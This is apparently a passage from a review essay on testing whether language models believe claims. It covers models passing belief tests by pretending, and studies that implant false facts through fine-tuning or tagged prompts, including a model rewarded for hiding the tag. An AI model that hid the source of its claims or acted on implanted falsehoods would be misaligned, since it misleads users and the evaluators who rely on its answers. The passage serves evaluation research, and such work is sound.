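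### Pretending to believe

A serious weakness of these tests is that a model can pass many of them by pretending. When a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly, the model scored 100% on four common measures of belief in the false claim: multiple-choice questions with and without the true answer among the options, open questions, and a reasoned choice between the true and false versions. A truth score would presumably have favoured the false claim too, since the model gave the false answer whenever asked.

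A reasonable reply is that researchers can avoid prompts that assign a role or offer an opinion. Without these, a model will usually answer from whatever information it has, so its score is still evidence of what it believes. A pregnancy test is similarly useful even though adding hormones to the sample could produce a false positive. The reply is weaker when researchers use the same measures to develop ways of implanting beliefs, because a method may score well by teaching the model to role-play.

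Slocum and colleagues found that the model did well on direct questions with their own pretend prompt, but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. With the honey prompt, however, the model still scored at or near 100% when the test added warnings or stated the true fact. Scrutiny therefore doesn't reliably expose pretending. Raising the stakes may work better. In a test where the false fact was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the user was about to drink some, the model scored only 20% with the pretend prompt. But a model fine-tuned on documents about bleach scored even lower, so the test may have measured caution about harm as much as belief.

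Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train models to treat any fact inside a special tag as their own knowledge. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of such responses on facts not used in training rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts, but no more than 20% of the time without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag.

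Sutradhar and Roger say that behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a claim or is only going along with it, so they translated Qwen3-8B's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact in the tag. In the trained model, they were no more common for false facts than for true ones, which suggests that it wasn't internally rejecting the false facts. The evidence is weaker for a version that was also rewarded for not mentioning the tag, since it may have learned only not to mention it.

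The same study puts answer words to good use by testing whether models can tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after prompts such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", averaging over three wordings and three system prompts. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact became worse at this, although their results on three standard benchmarks hardly changed.

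### Are output probabilities credences?

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who write that a model is 80% confident of something generally mean it literally, so the claim can be false. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the usual experiments may not measure them, in which case most published claims about model confidence would be wrong.

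Sceptics object that a language model only predicts words. Bender and colleagues call such a system a "stochastic parrot", and Shanahan compares its knowledge to that of an encyclopedia. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict words, so whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) supports this reply with a concrete mechanism. In real text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model can therefore predict the next statement better if it distinguishes the two kinds of text. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false. This shows how training on text could produce an internal encoding of truth,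 but not that a large model's answer to a true-or-false question reflects that encoding.

A base model's output probabilities have one advantage over a probe's, because pretraining rewards the model itself for getting them right. But they predict how a text will continue, whether or not the continuation is true, and later training often distorts them. It is safest to treat an output probability as evidence about the model's credence, if the model has one, rather than as the credence itself.

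Some researchers avoid the question by defining belief through behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, use "the model believes a fact" to mean that it behaves as if it does. On that definition, a truth score is one small sample of the relevant behaviour.

### What a score would have to satisfy

Coherence is the easiest condition to test. If a score expresses a credence, a statement and its negation should receive opposite truth scores, and "A and B" should never be more probable than A. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results on suggestibility showed that answer-word scores can fail such tests.

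Passing these tests wouldn't be enough, because the property "true and commonly believed" obeys the same rules. For any property *P*,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ or not } P) = 1$$

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe trained only to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. The probe met that requirement almost perfectly by detecting the word "not", but its accuracy in telling true statements from false ones was between 50% and 57%.

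The score should also stay about the same when the wording changes but the claim doesn't. Swapping answer letters showed that this stability varies greatly between models. Schouten and colleagues' test with unrelated premises is stricter, and Llama 2 7B failed it. A stable score could still reflect a bias towards answering yes or a role that training has made permanent.

Use in action is the hardest condition to meet, and the one researchers have tested least for truth scores. Slocum and colleagues tested it thoroughly, but for implanted facts, and they had another model judge the written responses. Their finding that answer probabilities predict how successfully a fact is implanted comes closest to linking a score with later behaviour. A direct test would score a few hundred claims in a neutral prompt, then give the model tasks that depend on those claims but don't mention them, as the oven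 code depends on the baking temperature. If the model acted on the claims it scored high and ignored those it scored low, there would be a much better case for saying that the scores measure belief.
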